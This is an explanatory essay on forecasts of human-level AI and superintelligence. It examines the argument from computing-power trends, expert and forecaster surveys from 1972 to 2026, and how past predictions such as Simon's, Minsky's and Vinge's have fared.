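# Forecasts of human-level and superhuman AI within about thirty years, and the assumption that computing power is the route

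## The forecast, the argument behind it, and the terms

Forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of when machines will be able to do the full range of mental work that people do, not only work in single fields such as chess or translation. Researchers have made them since the field began in the 1950s. Müller and Bostrom recall in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that promises of human-level AI within a few decades soon followed the first statement of the idea. Thirty years is a common figure. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave it in 1993 for superhuman intelligence, though most recent surveys and forecasts give shorter times.

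Computer hardware enters these forecasts because its progress is easy to measure. Early AI researchers didn't know what program to write, and their computers were too slow. Only the second problem has a curve that tracks progress on it. That curve is Moore's law, the observation that chip makers double the density of their circuits every one to two years, and with it roughly double the computing power that a given sum buys.

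Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used that curve to forecast when supercomputers would match the processing power of the human brain. He estimated the brain's processing power and extended the trend in processor speed until it reached that level. This forecast covers only hardware. Bostrom acknowledged that human-level intelligence also needs software, and he looked to neuroscience to supply it by working out how the brain learns. In a 2008 postscript, he added that he had only outlined a case and that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below one half. A bolder version of the argument holds that, with enough computing power, researchers could find the right program by searching for it, without first learning from neuroscience how intelligence works. The hardware trend would then also predict when the software would arrive.

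### AGI, HLMI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, though definitions vary somewhat. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, requires only median human performance on most cognitive tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, refers to performance at or above human level on most economically valuable work.

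Müller and Bostrom coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a questionnaire in 2012 and 2013, because the familiar terms would have tied their questions to particular camps. They meant a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. AI Impacts, a research group that has since run several large surveys of AI researchers, kept the term but requires that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The two definitions are easy to confuse, though machines could meet the older one years before the stricter one. Language models drafted most of the text by Sarma and colleagues, which uses the stricter definition in its summary and the older one in a later chapter.

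Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain. In his 1998 definition, Bostrom included scientific creativity and social skills among these domains and compared the machine with the best individual brains. Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard, requiring a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem.

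A date for one of these therefore does not apply to another. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosopher's analysis of the idea that machines will design ever better machines, distinguishes three levels: AI at least as intelligent as an average human, AI more intelligent than any human, and AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each step up has its own premise and time frame. Müller and Bostrom likewise asked separately how likely it is that, once HLMI exists, machines will greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, or within thirty.

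There are reasons to expect a short gap between HLMI and superintelligence. Human-level systems could help build their successors, and Bostrom notes that faster processors alone would produce a machine that thinks like a person but several times faster. But the gap needs its own estimate, and a forecaster cannot simply add it to the date for HLMI. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to HLMI by 2050, and even odds to superintelligence within twenty years of HLMI, whenever that comes. The chance that both happen on schedule is one in four. Other combinations, such as early HLMI followed by a gap of more than twenty years, raise the chance of superintelligence by 2070, but not necessarily to one half.

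A capability can also exist before it is widely used or has much effect on society. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045, who may both be right. Some forecasts, including Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, predict when "transformative AI" will arrive, meaning AI that changes society as much as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution did.

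### What a forecast year means

Surveys usually report a median year. Müller and Bostrom asked each respondent for the years by which HLMI would have a 10, a 50 and a 90 per cent probability of existing. Suppose that five people answer the 50 per cent question with 2040, 2045, 2055, 2080 and 2400. The median, or middle answer, is 2055, but the mean is 2124 because of the one answer of 2400. Such outliers are always late, since nobody can name a year already past, while Müller and Bostrom's form accepted any year up to 5000 and had a box for "never". They left the "never" answers out of their averages, which can only make the reported dates earlier.

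A median of 2055 means that half of this imaginary group names 2055 or an earlier year as the date by which HLMI has even odds of arriving, and half names 2055 or a later year. The person in the middle thinks it just as likely that 2055 will pass without HLMI, so the median should not be read as the year in which experts expect it.

A forecast of "thirty years from now" points to a later date each time someone repeats it, while a forecast of "2055" stays fixed until anyone can check it. A forecaster who says "thirty years from now" in 1995 means 2025, but one who repeats it in 2005 means 2035. Each separate forecast can fail, but if people keep repeating it, the latest date is always thirty years away. Müller and Bostrom remark that predictions tend to fall about 25 years ahead whenever one asks. Sarma and colleagues report the same pattern, which they call a "moving horizon", and caution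 that the finding rests on limited data.

### The argument in four premises

Compute is the amount of calculation used or available, whatever the hardware. It is measured in FLOP; one FLOP is a single floating-point arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, so a machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁶ seconds, about twelve days, performs 10²¹ FLOP. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Most modern AI systems are neural networks, large formulas with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters through a very long series of small corrections, and inference is the use of the finished network, for instance to answer a question. "Enough compute" can therefore mean enough to run an intelligent program or enough to find one. A comparison with the speed of the brain is relevant to running the program,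 but finding it may take many orders of magnitude more compute.

Put in full, the argument from hardware to a date runs as follows:

1. A program with general intelligence exists, and it could run on hardware that people are able to build.
2. Given enough compute, a search that needs little understanding of intelligence would find such a program.
3. That much compute will be available within about thirty years.
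4. Nothing else holds the search back, such as a lack of data, of a test of success, or of an environment to train in.

If all four are true, people will be able to produce a generally intelligent program within about thirty years. Disasters, loss of interest or deliberate prevention could still stop them from doing so. Chalmers calls these "defeaters" and sets them aside.

If premise 1 is false, there is nothing for a search to find. The usual argument for it is based on the brain. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely, and that the emulation would be AI. Some critics hold that no computer could reproduce what the brain does. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build artificial systems that use those processes.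 Artificial intelligence would still be possible in that case, but premise 1 would remain unsupported, since such a system would not be a program that a search on ordinary computers could find.

The clause about hardware also matters. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, calls it code that would produce a superintelligent agent if given physically impossible amounts of computing power. Genewein and colleagues make the stricter claim that nothing can compute AIXI exactly, and that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of compute to improve steadily.

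A failure of premise 3 would damage the forecast least, because the date would move back and a forecaster could work out a new one from the slower trend. Thirty years is still a long time to extend a trend. Bostrom doubted in 1998 that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond about fifteen years. After that, he wrote, one has to ask what is physically feasible, which does not establish when it will happen. Better chips are also only one source of growth. Developers can spend more on chips, and algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, lets them reach the same result with less compute. Genewein and colleagues multiply these three factors to get a growth rate for effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods since a base year.

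If premise 4 is false, adding compute does not speed up the search, and the date depends on whatever else is scarce. Any search has to tell better candidates from worse ones, which is hard for general intelligence. Checking whether a program can carry out most human professions requires letting it try, and much of that work has to happen in real time. Genewein and colleagues list this among the limits on any intelligence, however great, since faster thinking cannot shorten an experiment where simulation is not precise enough to replace it.

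The forecast depends most on premise 2. If that premise is false, the date depends on insight, and hardware trends can at best give a date before which success is unlikely, because the machines would be too weak to run the program even if someone had it. Chalmers took this view in 2010, judging that software was the biggest bottleneck and hardware extrapolation therefore a poor guide. He also thought that nobody had come close to the right algorithms. That judgement predates the era of large neural networks, but the logical point does not depend on it. Bostrom took a middle position in 2014, writing that massive hardware could "to a certain extent" substitute for deep mathematical insight. A forecaster who agrees must also estimate how much hardware can make up for a given lack of insight, which hardware trends do not show.

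### Three things called brute force

Premise 2 is more plausible for some kinds of search than for others. People use "brute force" for at least three procedures, and a toy problem shows how they differ. The task is to sort a few numbers into ascending order using only steps that compare the numbers in two given positions and swap them if they are in the wrong order. A fixed list of such steps, known as a sorting network, is a very simple sorting program.

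Enumeration means writing out every candidate and testing each one. With three numbers, there are three pairs of positions and three steps are enough, so there are 27 candidates. Several of them correctly sort all six possible orders of three different numbers. All the searcher needs to know about sorting is how to recognise a sorted list. With nine numbers, there are 36 pairs, and the smallest network that works has 25 steps, a result listed in the bibliography of *Sorting Networks* (2015). There are 36²⁵, or about 10³⁹, candidates of that length.

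The same problem arises sooner with ordinary machine instructions. In 2023 the developers of AlphaDev, an AI system that writes sorting programs, published a 17-instruction program for sorting three numbers and stated that no shorter one exists. They said they had proved this by enumerating roughly 10³² programs in a little over three days. No computer could run that many one by one in that time, so most must have been eliminated by pruning rules, which discard whole families of candidates untested. Such rules are already a form of understanding. The search also evidently missed some programs, because *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presented two counterexamples.

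To evolve a program by variation and selection, a computer starts with a batch of random lists of steps. It scores each list by how many test inputs it sorts, throws away the worst, copies the best with random changes, and repeats this over many generations. A half-right program has to score better than a useless one, or there is nothing to select. *Stepping Stones to Inductive Synthesis of Low-Level Looping Programs* (2018) gives some idea of how much such scores help, although its method, which moves from one program to another as the share of correct answers rises, only partly imitates evolution. On the paper's smallest problem, which takes five instructions, exhaustive search in random order needed an expected 400 million tries, over a thousand times as many as the scored search. The scored search also produced a working sorting program. One tiny problem proves little about large ones,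 though the paper argues that the gap could grow rapidly with program length.

To train a large network to sort using a general method, researchers start with random parameters and show the network many shuffled lists together with the sorted versions. After each batch, they use calculus to compute a gradient, which tells them how to adjust every parameter to reduce the error. The trained network can sort, at least on lists like those in its training, but nobody has written the procedure down or can easily read it off the parameters. People did choose the layout of the network, the examples and the measure of error. AlphaDev is a hybrid, a network trained by trial and reward to search for programs.

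Strictly, only enumeration is brute-force search, which tries many candidates with little or no knowledge of which are promising. The other two are guided search, which uses earlier results or gradients to choose the next candidate. But people also use the term more loosely. In 2014, Bostrom put genetic algorithms, a form of artificial evolution, under the heading "Brute Force".

Tim Tyler, in a talk on the difficulty of building AI, considers the claim that the design of the human brain would fit on a CD-ROM. He replies that even if it does, an exhaustive search through everything a CD-ROM could hold would easily take longer than the history of the universe. Genewein and colleagues state more generally that brute-force search with more compute fails in chess and virtually every other domain beyond toy problems, and that breakthroughs have come from more efficient ways of searching. Both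 points seriously weaken premise 2 if the search is enumeration. They don't apply to evolution and training, which test only a tiny fraction of the possible candidates. But evolution and training need guidance, in the form of a graded score, suitable data or a sensible layout to start from. The more of this guidance people can supply only by understanding intelligence, the weaker premise 2 becomes for these methods too.

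## What surveys of researchers and forecasters found

### Two intervals of about thirty years

Experts in early polls did not consistently put human-level AI thirty years away. Müller and Bostrom collected several of these polls before writing their own questionnaire. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. The most common answer was more than fifty years, and only 1 per cent chose ten years. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 123 people said how soon they thought machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 41 per cent answered more than fifty years and another 41 per cent answered "never". Dates near the middle of this century came from smaller and more specialised meetings. At a 2011 conference on machine intelligence, 35 respondents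 gave a median date of 2050 for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI.

For their own survey, Müller and Bostrom wrote to about 550 people in four groups between November 2012 and May 2013.

| Group | Answers | Response rate | Median year for even odds of HLMI | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years after HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 | 60% |
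| Two Oxford conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 | 90% |
| Greek association for AI | 26 of 250 | 10% | 2050 | 55% |
| 100 of the most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 | 75% |

People from the AGI conferences gave 72 of the 170 answers. They belong to a part of the field committed to general intelligence, and their median date was the earliest. Without them the overall median would probably have been close to 2050. Müller and Bostrom had also organised or hosted the conferences the first two groups came from, so many respondents knew who was asking. Their summary gives a range of 2040 to 2050 for HLMI, which was then about 27 to 38 years away.

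In the same summary, Müller and Bostrom write that experts expect superintelligence "in less than 30 years thereafter", meaning after HLMI. Without "thereafter", this second thirty-year interval appears to start at the time of the survey, and the latest date for superintelligence moves from 2070 or 2080 to the early 2040s. Even the full sentence is more confident than the survey answers. Respondents gave a median probability of 75 per cent, and a mean of 62, that superintelligence would follow within thirty years of HLMI. The median among the most-cited authors was 50 per cent, so the median respondent in that group thought a longer gap just as likely.

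AI Impacts also asked about the two intervals separately in its later surveys. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans in all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60 per cent chance that it would be within thirty years. The thirty-year figure was 50 per cent in 2016.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run four surveys with almost identical questions, which makes them the best record of how researchers' forecast dates have changed. For the 2016 and 2022 surveys, it contacted researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. Other researchers ran a follow-up in 2019, but according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), they changed many questions, including the definition of HLMI, so their forecast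 dates are not directly comparable with those in the series.

The dates for the first three surveys below come from a journal paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth survey. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The dates given here for that survey come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). "Full automation" in the last column refers to a separate question about occupations.

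| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% year for HLMI | Years ahead | 50% year for full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | above 15% | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 or 2060 | 37 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Portfolio gives the 2022 forecast as 2059, while Grace and colleagues give it as 2060. The difference may be only rounding, because Grace and colleagues also describe the forecast as 37 years away, which would be 2059.

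The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. Over those eight years the date moved 19 years earlier, rather than receding as time passed. "Thirty years" fairly describes what these researchers thought around 2022 or 2023, when the figure was between 37 and 24 years, but it is too long for their view in December 2024. The date they gave then, 2042, is sixteen years from October 2026.

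Their answers about particular tasks moved much less. AI Impacts also asks when AI will be able to do tasks such as folding laundry, building a payment website or writing a bestselling novel. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys came forward by one year on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with 2016, 15 had later dates than before. Dates only a few years away have less room to fall than the HLMI date, which dropped by 13 years. Still, if researchers had reached their HLMI date by adding up the remaining tasks, faster progress should have shown up in the task dates as well, so it is more likely that they changed their general impression of the field.

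### From thousands of answers to one year

The year in the table is not a median of the years that researchers named. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10 per cent chance by 2030, 50 by 2045 and 90 by 2090. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three pairs. The curve belongs to a family called gamma distributions and shows the probability that HLMI has arrived after any number of years. It has two adjustable numbers, so it usually passes near the three points and not exactly through them. They then average the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to HLMI within t years, the pooled probability among n respondents is

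F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the reported date is the point at which F(t) reaches one half.

Suppose three respondents give HLMI within thirty years a chance of 95, 50 and 5 per cent. The mean is 50 per cent, so the pooled date is thirty years away. If the sceptic lowers 5 per cent to zero, the mean drops to about 48 and the date moves a little later. If the three had named years instead, the average could have jumped by centuries. But a confident minority can still make the pooled date earlier. If the answers are 95, 40 and 40 per cent, the mean is 58 and the pooled date is less than thirty years away, although two of the three think HLMI in that time less likely than not.

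Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100 per cent, so someone who thinks that HLMI may never come is represented by a curve on which it comes very late. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and pointed out that both the fitting and the pooling depend on judgement, so different analysts can get somewhat different dates from the same answers.

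The wording of the question makes a larger difference. AI Impacts asks half of its respondents how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and asks the other half how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone with a settled view should give equivalent answers to both questions. In 2023, however, the first group's answers put a 50 per cent chance of HLMI 17 years away (2040), and the second group's put it 34 years away (2057). The published date of 2047 combines the two. The fixed-years wording also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. One possible reason is that a list ending in "50 years" makes fifty years seem an ordinary time to wait.

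The trend in these surveys deserves more trust than any one of their dates. The two wordings gave answers 17 years apart, a larger gap than the 13-year fall between 2022 and 2023. But AI Impacts used both wordings in both years, so the fall is still good evidence that opinion changed. Even the later 2023 answer, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. Among respondents given fixed probabilities, Grace and colleagues found that chance was a very unlikely explanation for the fall (p = 0.0001).

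### Every task or every occupation

For the question on full automation, an occupation counts as automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation means that every occupation is automatable. As with HLMI, the question is only whether machines could do the work.

Respondents have consistently forecast full automation of occupations later than HLMI, by 75 years in 2016, about a century in 2022, 69 years in 2023 and 56 in December 2024. The gap is puzzling because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap, but they point to two differences in how they asked. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. And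 before the question on full automation, respondents had to date the automation of four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, which may well have led them to give a later date. Other respondents may think of a task as small and well defined, and of an occupation as including responsibility, judgement and dealings with other people.

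Grace and colleagues also calculated a date in a third way. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at that rate, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years from the same survey's HLMI question and far from the 93 years from its question on full automation. But the estimate covers each area separately, and human-level performance in most areas does not amount to a machine that can do everything.

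AI researchers in one survey expected human-level AI by the 2040s when asked about HLMI, but their answers to another question pointed to the end of the century. The wording of the HLMI question may have led them to overlook difficulties, or the wording of the other question may have led them to dwell on one. The surveys alone are not enough to determine which.

### Forecasting panels and websites

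The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts several times a year and compares their answers with those of superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. It asked about AGI in April and May 2026 and published the answers in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey defines AGI as AI that can outperform a professional who is better than nine in ten colleagues, in every mainly non-physical occupation.

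The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median year of arrival was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These years leave out the cases in which AGI does not arrive this century. Someone who held exactly the experts' median views would therefore give AGI a 40 per cent chance (half of 80 per cent) of existing by 2050. The chance would reach 50 per cent some time after 2050, when the conditional probability reached 62.5 per cent (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5).

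The institute asked when most panellists would agree that AGI exists. Unlike "when will AGI exist?", this question has a clear way to be settled, but its answer is a forecast of the panel's opinion. An expert who expects AGI in 2045, and expects most panellists to take another five years to accept it, should answer 2050.

The panel's date is later than the AI Impacts survey's 2042. From the definitions alone, one would expect the opposite order, because HLMI also covers physical work and must be cheaper than human labour. The institute asked about occupations, which in the AI Impacts surveys goes with much later answers, but it also asked different people and imposed different conditions, so nobody can assign the difference to one cause. Experts within the panel also disagree widely. Sarma and colleagues report the panel's 2025 answers on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize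 Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent or more and another quarter at 30 per cent or less. According to Portfolio, the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

Dates on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, are much earlier. On 26 July 2026 its forecasters put a "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. About 1,800 people took part in the first forecast and about 1,900 in the second. To count as weakly general AI, a single system must do well on tests of conversation and language, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The tests for the first general AI system are harder and include a two-hour conversation with judges who try to expose the machine and the assembly of a model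 car from instructions. A system could pass all of these tests and still be unable to do many people's jobs, so the 2032 date and the 2042 date for HLMI could both be right.

Grace and colleagues record that the Metaculus median fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, had a median of 2043 in 2023. Most of these forecasts, like those in the AI Impacts series, now fall well within thirty years. The longest forecasts are for questions about whole occupations.

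### Whether respondents expect computing power to be enough

A researcher can expect HLMI by the 2040s without thinking that hardware will produce it. Few surveys include questions about why respondents chose their dates, but Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI and let people choose as many as they liked. Faster computing hardware came fifth, chosen by 37 per cent of respondents. Cognitive science led with 48 per cent, followed by integrated cognitive architectures (designs that combine memory, reasoning and other faculties in one system) and algorithms taken from neuroscience, with 42 per cent each, and neural networks, with 40. Evolutionary algorithms, the approach on the list closest to a blind search, got 29 per cent. About a third chose "Other method(s) currently completely unknown".

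Most respondents in 2012 and 2013 therefore did not count hardware among the main contributors. The most popular choices were ways of understanding how minds work, which is closer to the view that software needs insight than to premise 2. Even choosing hardware would not have shown support for premise 2, since nearly everyone agrees that an intelligent program needs a fast enough machine. Müller and Bostrom also found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave. One would expect some correlation if belief in hardware had led people to give earlier dates.

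The answers to this question should be read with some caution. Nearly 18 per cent of respondents ticked the statement that no method would ever contribute to HLMI, but only 4 per cent said that the probability of HLMI would never reach 50 per cent. Some respondents evidently did not read the two questions together, or did not take the list very seriously.

A survey for the 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, addressed scaling more directly. Of 475 respondents, 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI. This is the clearest evidence that researchers reject the idea that scaling these approaches will be enough. But "current approaches" meant the training of large neural networks, which is a guided search. A respondent could doubt that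 it leads to AGI and still believe that some other search would succeed with far more compute. Others may think that AGI requires mostly scaling, plus one missing idea. The survey also predates the models of late 2025 and 2026.

A small poll from October 2026 suggests that the doubt has weakened but not disappeared. The technology site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had written or contributed to papers on AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article. Of these, 52 per cent said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19 per cent thought current methods sufficient, and 26 per cent thought they might be. The poll had few respondents and its question differed from the AAAI survey's, so it cannot precisely measure how opinion has changed since then.

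The Cybernews survey shows how loosely respondents' dates for AGI are connected to their reasons. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. By that definition, 22 per cent said that AGI already exists, 24 per cent expected it within two years and 19 per cent in three to five years, which makes 66 per cent when the unrounded figures are added. Since 52 per cent said that AGI takes a fundamental breakthrough, at least 18 per cent must have believed both that it does and that AGI is here or at most five years off. Those among them who place AGI in the future expect someone to have the missing idea soon, and a curve of computing power cannot support that forecast.

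Agreement on a date near 2040 is weak evidence for the argument from hardware. Some of the people who made these forecasts reject the argument, others were never asked about it, and where someone checked, the date did not depend on it.

### Who answers, and how well they can know

Survey results can be skewed when the people who answer differ from those who do not. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field. People who choose to work on AI presumably think more highly of its prospects than those who left or never joined, and even a 100% response rate would not correct for that.

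AI Impacts took several precautions against drawing a skewed sample of researchers in the field. Katja Grace, who led the survey, defends her methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She says the team personally invited every author whose address it could find, described the topic only vaguely, sent repeated reminders and paid people to take part. About 95 per cent of those who began the 2023 survey finished it. Only 7.6 per cent said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than humans, according to Grace and colleagues, so enthusiasts and campaigners cannot have made up most of the sample.

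At least one of the biases that AI Impacts could measure made the forecast date too late. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI sooner than others but responded at only 84 per cent of the average rate, so equal participation would have given a slightly earlier date. Portfolio reports that the 2024 sample probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its list. If these researchers expect faster progress, as the heads of their companies do, including too few of them makes the date later. They may know more about the newest systems, but they also have more incentive to believe in them.

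A larger sample does not solve these problems. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, in what they believe is the largest such survey. AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4 per cent, against 15 per cent for its own 2023 survey. Grace has an obvious interest in that comparison, but a low response rate does matter, because the 96 per cent who did not reply could hold very different views from the 4 per cent who did, however many replies there were. The same problem applies, less severely, to the 10 per cent response rate of December 2024.

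The respondents' lack of forecasting skill is a more serious weakness. They know how AI systems work, but that doesn't mean they can predict what the field will do in twenty years, and few of them have ever had a long-range forecast scored. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that experts often forecast their own subject poorly and that there is no established method for making such judgements well. But they note that the average of many guesses can be fairly accurate even when most of the guesses are poor.

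That defence works only for errors that differ from person to person. Averaging cancels some of the error when one respondent's date is too early and another's is too late, but not when everyone errs in the same direction. Question wording causes this shared kind of error. When AI Impacts posed the question differently to a random half of its sample, that half's overall answer shifted by 17 years. Larger surveys have narrower margins of error, but as Grace and colleagues explain, the margin describes how well they know the average opinion of researchers, not how close that opinion is to the truth.

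AI Impacts treats the dates as rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable. They can rule out some claims, such as that only a few enthusiasts consider human-level AI possible within a few decades, but they cannot show whether 2042 is more accurate than 2032 or 2060. Judging accuracy requires comparing forecasts with what later happened, which is already possible for some of the respondents' near-term predictions.

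## How past forecasts have fared

### Early forecasts and their deadlines

People who complain that human-level AI is always a few decades away usually cite a few famous forecasts whose deadlines have mostly passed.

| Forecaster | Year | What machines would do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing | 1950 | Pass a conversation test 30% of the time | 2000 |
| Herbert Simon | 1960 | Be capable of any work a person can do | 1980 |
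| I. J. Good | 1962 | Take over the hardest problems of science | 1978 |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | Master nearly all kinds of intellectual work | "Within a generation" |
| Minsky, as *Life* magazine reported | 1970 | Match the general intelligence of an average person | 1973 to 1978 |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Exceed human intelligence | 2023, or 2030 at the latest |

Turing set a lower bar than the others, because a machine could pass his test and still be unable to do most jobs. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) gives his estimate as a 30 per cent pass rate by 2000, which no machine had achieved by then.

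Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The wiki *Timeline of AI timelines* dates this sentence to 1965, which makes the deadline 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), who read many early forecasts in their original context, dates it to 1960. He also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to list work in which people would keep the greatest comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment. But comparative advantage concerns cost, and Simon thought that machines would be able to do this work too, even though it would still pay to leave it to people. He forecast machines with the range of HLMI but not its low cost, and no machine had that range in 1985.

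The best-known forecast attributed to Minsky, another founder, may not be his. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* that Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said so. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to doubt the article. It contains plain errors, such as calling Turing "Ronald", and a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach said it contained imaginary quotations. But in 1967 Minsky himself wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that deadline passed in the 1990s.

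In 1959 the mathematician Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about twenty years. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978, and by 1970 he had moved it to 1994, give or take ten years.

Vinge's essay comes closest to the argument from hardware. He predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, largely because of the growth of computing power. Those thirty years ended in 2023 without it, so by that deadline the forecast failed. But he also wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, and that range is still open. If 2030 also passes without superhuman intelligence while computing power keeps growing, the mistake would be assuming that more computing power would produce it.

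These forecasts were not typical even when they were made. In Michie's 1972 poll, 27 per cent of the computer scientists expected adult human-level intelligence within twenty years. According to Muehlhauser, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973, and the enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", commercial programs for narrow purposes.

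### A collection of 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala tested the complaint on a larger sample. The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the stated year if the forecaster gave it even odds. If a forecaster had dated only partial AI or only superintelligence, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

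He also had to decide whether to read a phrase such as "within thirty years" as a range, and take its midpoint, or as an end date. Vinge's forecast becomes 2008 on the first reading and 2023 on the second. AI Impacts (2015) objects to using the midpoint because someone who says "in about 100 years" and someone who says "within about 100 years" probably do not disagree by fifty years.

Of the 95 predictions, 34 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. Armstrong wrote in a blog post, *AI timeline predictions*, that the data do not quite support the stereotype that predictors put AI 20 to 30 years away, but would support a stereotype of 15 to 25 years. But nearly two thirds of the predictions fall outside that range, and they often differ from each other by fifty years. The 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar spread, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected that newer ones contained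 the same errors.

When forecasts cluster at a similar number of years ahead, this suggests that the predicted date keeps receding only if people made the forecasts in different decades. If ten people name 2029 at various times between 2005 and 2012, their forecasts are 17 to 24 years ahead and all fall in the cluster, even though they agree on a fixed year. Much of the collection does come from a few connected sources. Muehlhauser traced about 70 per cent of what appears to be the same data to the earliest AI scientists, to a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and to people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

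AI Impacts tried to separate the two explanations. It edited the data to record, for each prediction, the first year in which the speaker claimed human-level AI was more likely than not. The median prediction was thirty years ahead. If forecasters had agreed on a fixed year, later predictions would have been fewer years ahead, and the correlation between a prediction's date and how far ahead it looked would be negative. The correlation was 0.13, so the distance hardly changed, as one would expect of a moving horizon. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so this is weak evidence about the long run.

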